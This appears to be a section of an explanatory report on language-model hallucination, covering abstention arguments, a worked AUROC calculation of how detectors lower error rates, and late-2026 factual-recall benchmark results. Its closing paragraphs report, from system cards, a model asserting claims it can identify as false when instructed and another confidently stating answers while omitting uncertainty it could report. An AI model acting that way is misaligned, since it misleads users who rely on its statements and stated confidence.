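### Whether abstention makes hallucination avoidable

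In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They give the example of a system that would not hallucinate because it answers using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's summary for general readers, also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, concludes that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining when uncertain, even though their accuracy will never reach 100%.

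The counterexample disproves the claim that every possible system must hallucinate. It is less informative about a general chatbot, because a system with a database can decide whether to abstain by checking whether the question is in it. A language model has to estimate whether it knows the answer, so abstaining when uncertain does not prevent it from stating false associations with high confidence.

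Developers could make a model abstain on everything, so the disagreement is about how much a model can answer while remaining reliable. Xu's point about finite experience rules out a guarantee of zero errors for any model that answers questions beyond a fixed list, but it is compatible with a very low error rate.

Kalai and colleagues count a response as an error if it contains any falsehood, a standard that is harder to meet in long answers. If a biography makes 50 independent claims and each is 99% likely to be true, the biography has only about a 60% chance of being free of errors. Declining to write it would withhold a lot of good information. The model instead needs a signal of how doubtful each claim is, so that it can leave out or qualify the doubtful ones.

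It is also unclear how much test scores explain hallucination. Developers select models partly on accuracy, which gives an incentive to guess, but the experiments with stated penalties don't isolate the effect of that incentive on training. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state how confident they want a model to be. Even a model trained to follow explicit thresholds would then have to judge how serious an error would be, for example that inventing a weight limit for a lift is worse than inventing an acronym.

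### What a weak signal can achieve

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 300 are wrong, and a detector withholds the answers with the lowest scores. Assume that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.758, the figure from Kirin's logic puzzles, then means that their average scores are 0.99 standard deviations apart. A cut-off that withholds 20% of the right answers (140 of 700) also withholds 56% of the wrong ones (168 of 300).

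That removes 140 right answers and 168 wrong ones. Of the 692 that remain, 132 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 30% to about 19%. The same calculation for other detectors, again withholding 140 right answers, gives:

| AUROC | Wrong answers withheld | Answers left | Share of these that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 90 | 770 | 27% |
| 0.758 | 168 | 692 | 19% |
| 0.90 | 250 | 610 | 8% |
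| 0.95 | 279 | 581 | 4% |

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how serious an error is. With an AUROC of 0.758, accuracy over all 1,000 questions drops from 70% to 56%, so the model would score worse on an ordinary benchmark. But if each wrong answer is penalized 3 points, the total score rises from −200 to 164.

A stricter cut-off cannot make a weak detector reliable. A detector with an AUROC of 0.758 would have to withhold all but about 83 of the 1,000 answers to bring the error rate down to 5%. As models improve, a larger share of the answers a weak detector withholds will also be correct. If only 50 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the original cut-off would withhold 28 of them along with 190 correct answers, so 87% of the withheld answers would be correct.

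If the system reasons for longer, searches for a source or passes the question to a person instead of just withholding an answer, many of the 140 right answers would still reach the user. Real scores may not follow bell curves, and detectors often do worse on new kinds of question, so these figures indicate the scale of the effect, not how well a particular product would do.

### Hallucination rates in late 2026

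The company Artificial Analysis runs an independent benchmark of factual recall in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. In November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Claude Fable 5.2 leads *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version introduced in October 2026, with 67. This version omits questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the comparison probably understates the improvement. Scores on the public and private questions are almost identical, so models don't seem to have gained much from seeing the public ones in advance.

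Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly at its highest effort setting. Its net score of 67 implies that about 12% of its answers are wrong and about 9% are partial or missing. So when the model doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time.

Artificial Analysis calls this last figure the hallucination rate. It is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, including abstentions and partial answers. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest rate on the board, at 4%. When these models don't give the right answer, they almost always abstain or answer only in part. The next lowest rate is 8%, for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, so a low rate doesn't require broad knowledge. The rate also doesn't show how many questions a model declined but could have answered correctly. Claude Fable 5.2, at different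 effort settings, has the three highest net scores despite its higher hallucination rate.

These rates describe recall, but a model that can search can also look facts up. Search helps most with facts the model never learned. Kalai and colleagues point out that it may not help with miscalculations, and that ordinary scoring still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing conclusive. Documents also add a source of error, because the model can misreport them. In its version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, Artificial Analysis now checks each piece of work against the source documents and gives no credit for work with a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

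Progress on abstention can reverse. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's report on the model's testing and safety, states that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search. It gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. Mythos 5.1 also follows instructions to assert claims it can identify as false more often, if it rates them as fairly harmless. A better error signal would not prevent those falsehoods, because the model can already identify them.

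The card for Claude Opus 5 describes a failure closer to ordinary hallucination. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about, leaving out uncertainty it could have reported.
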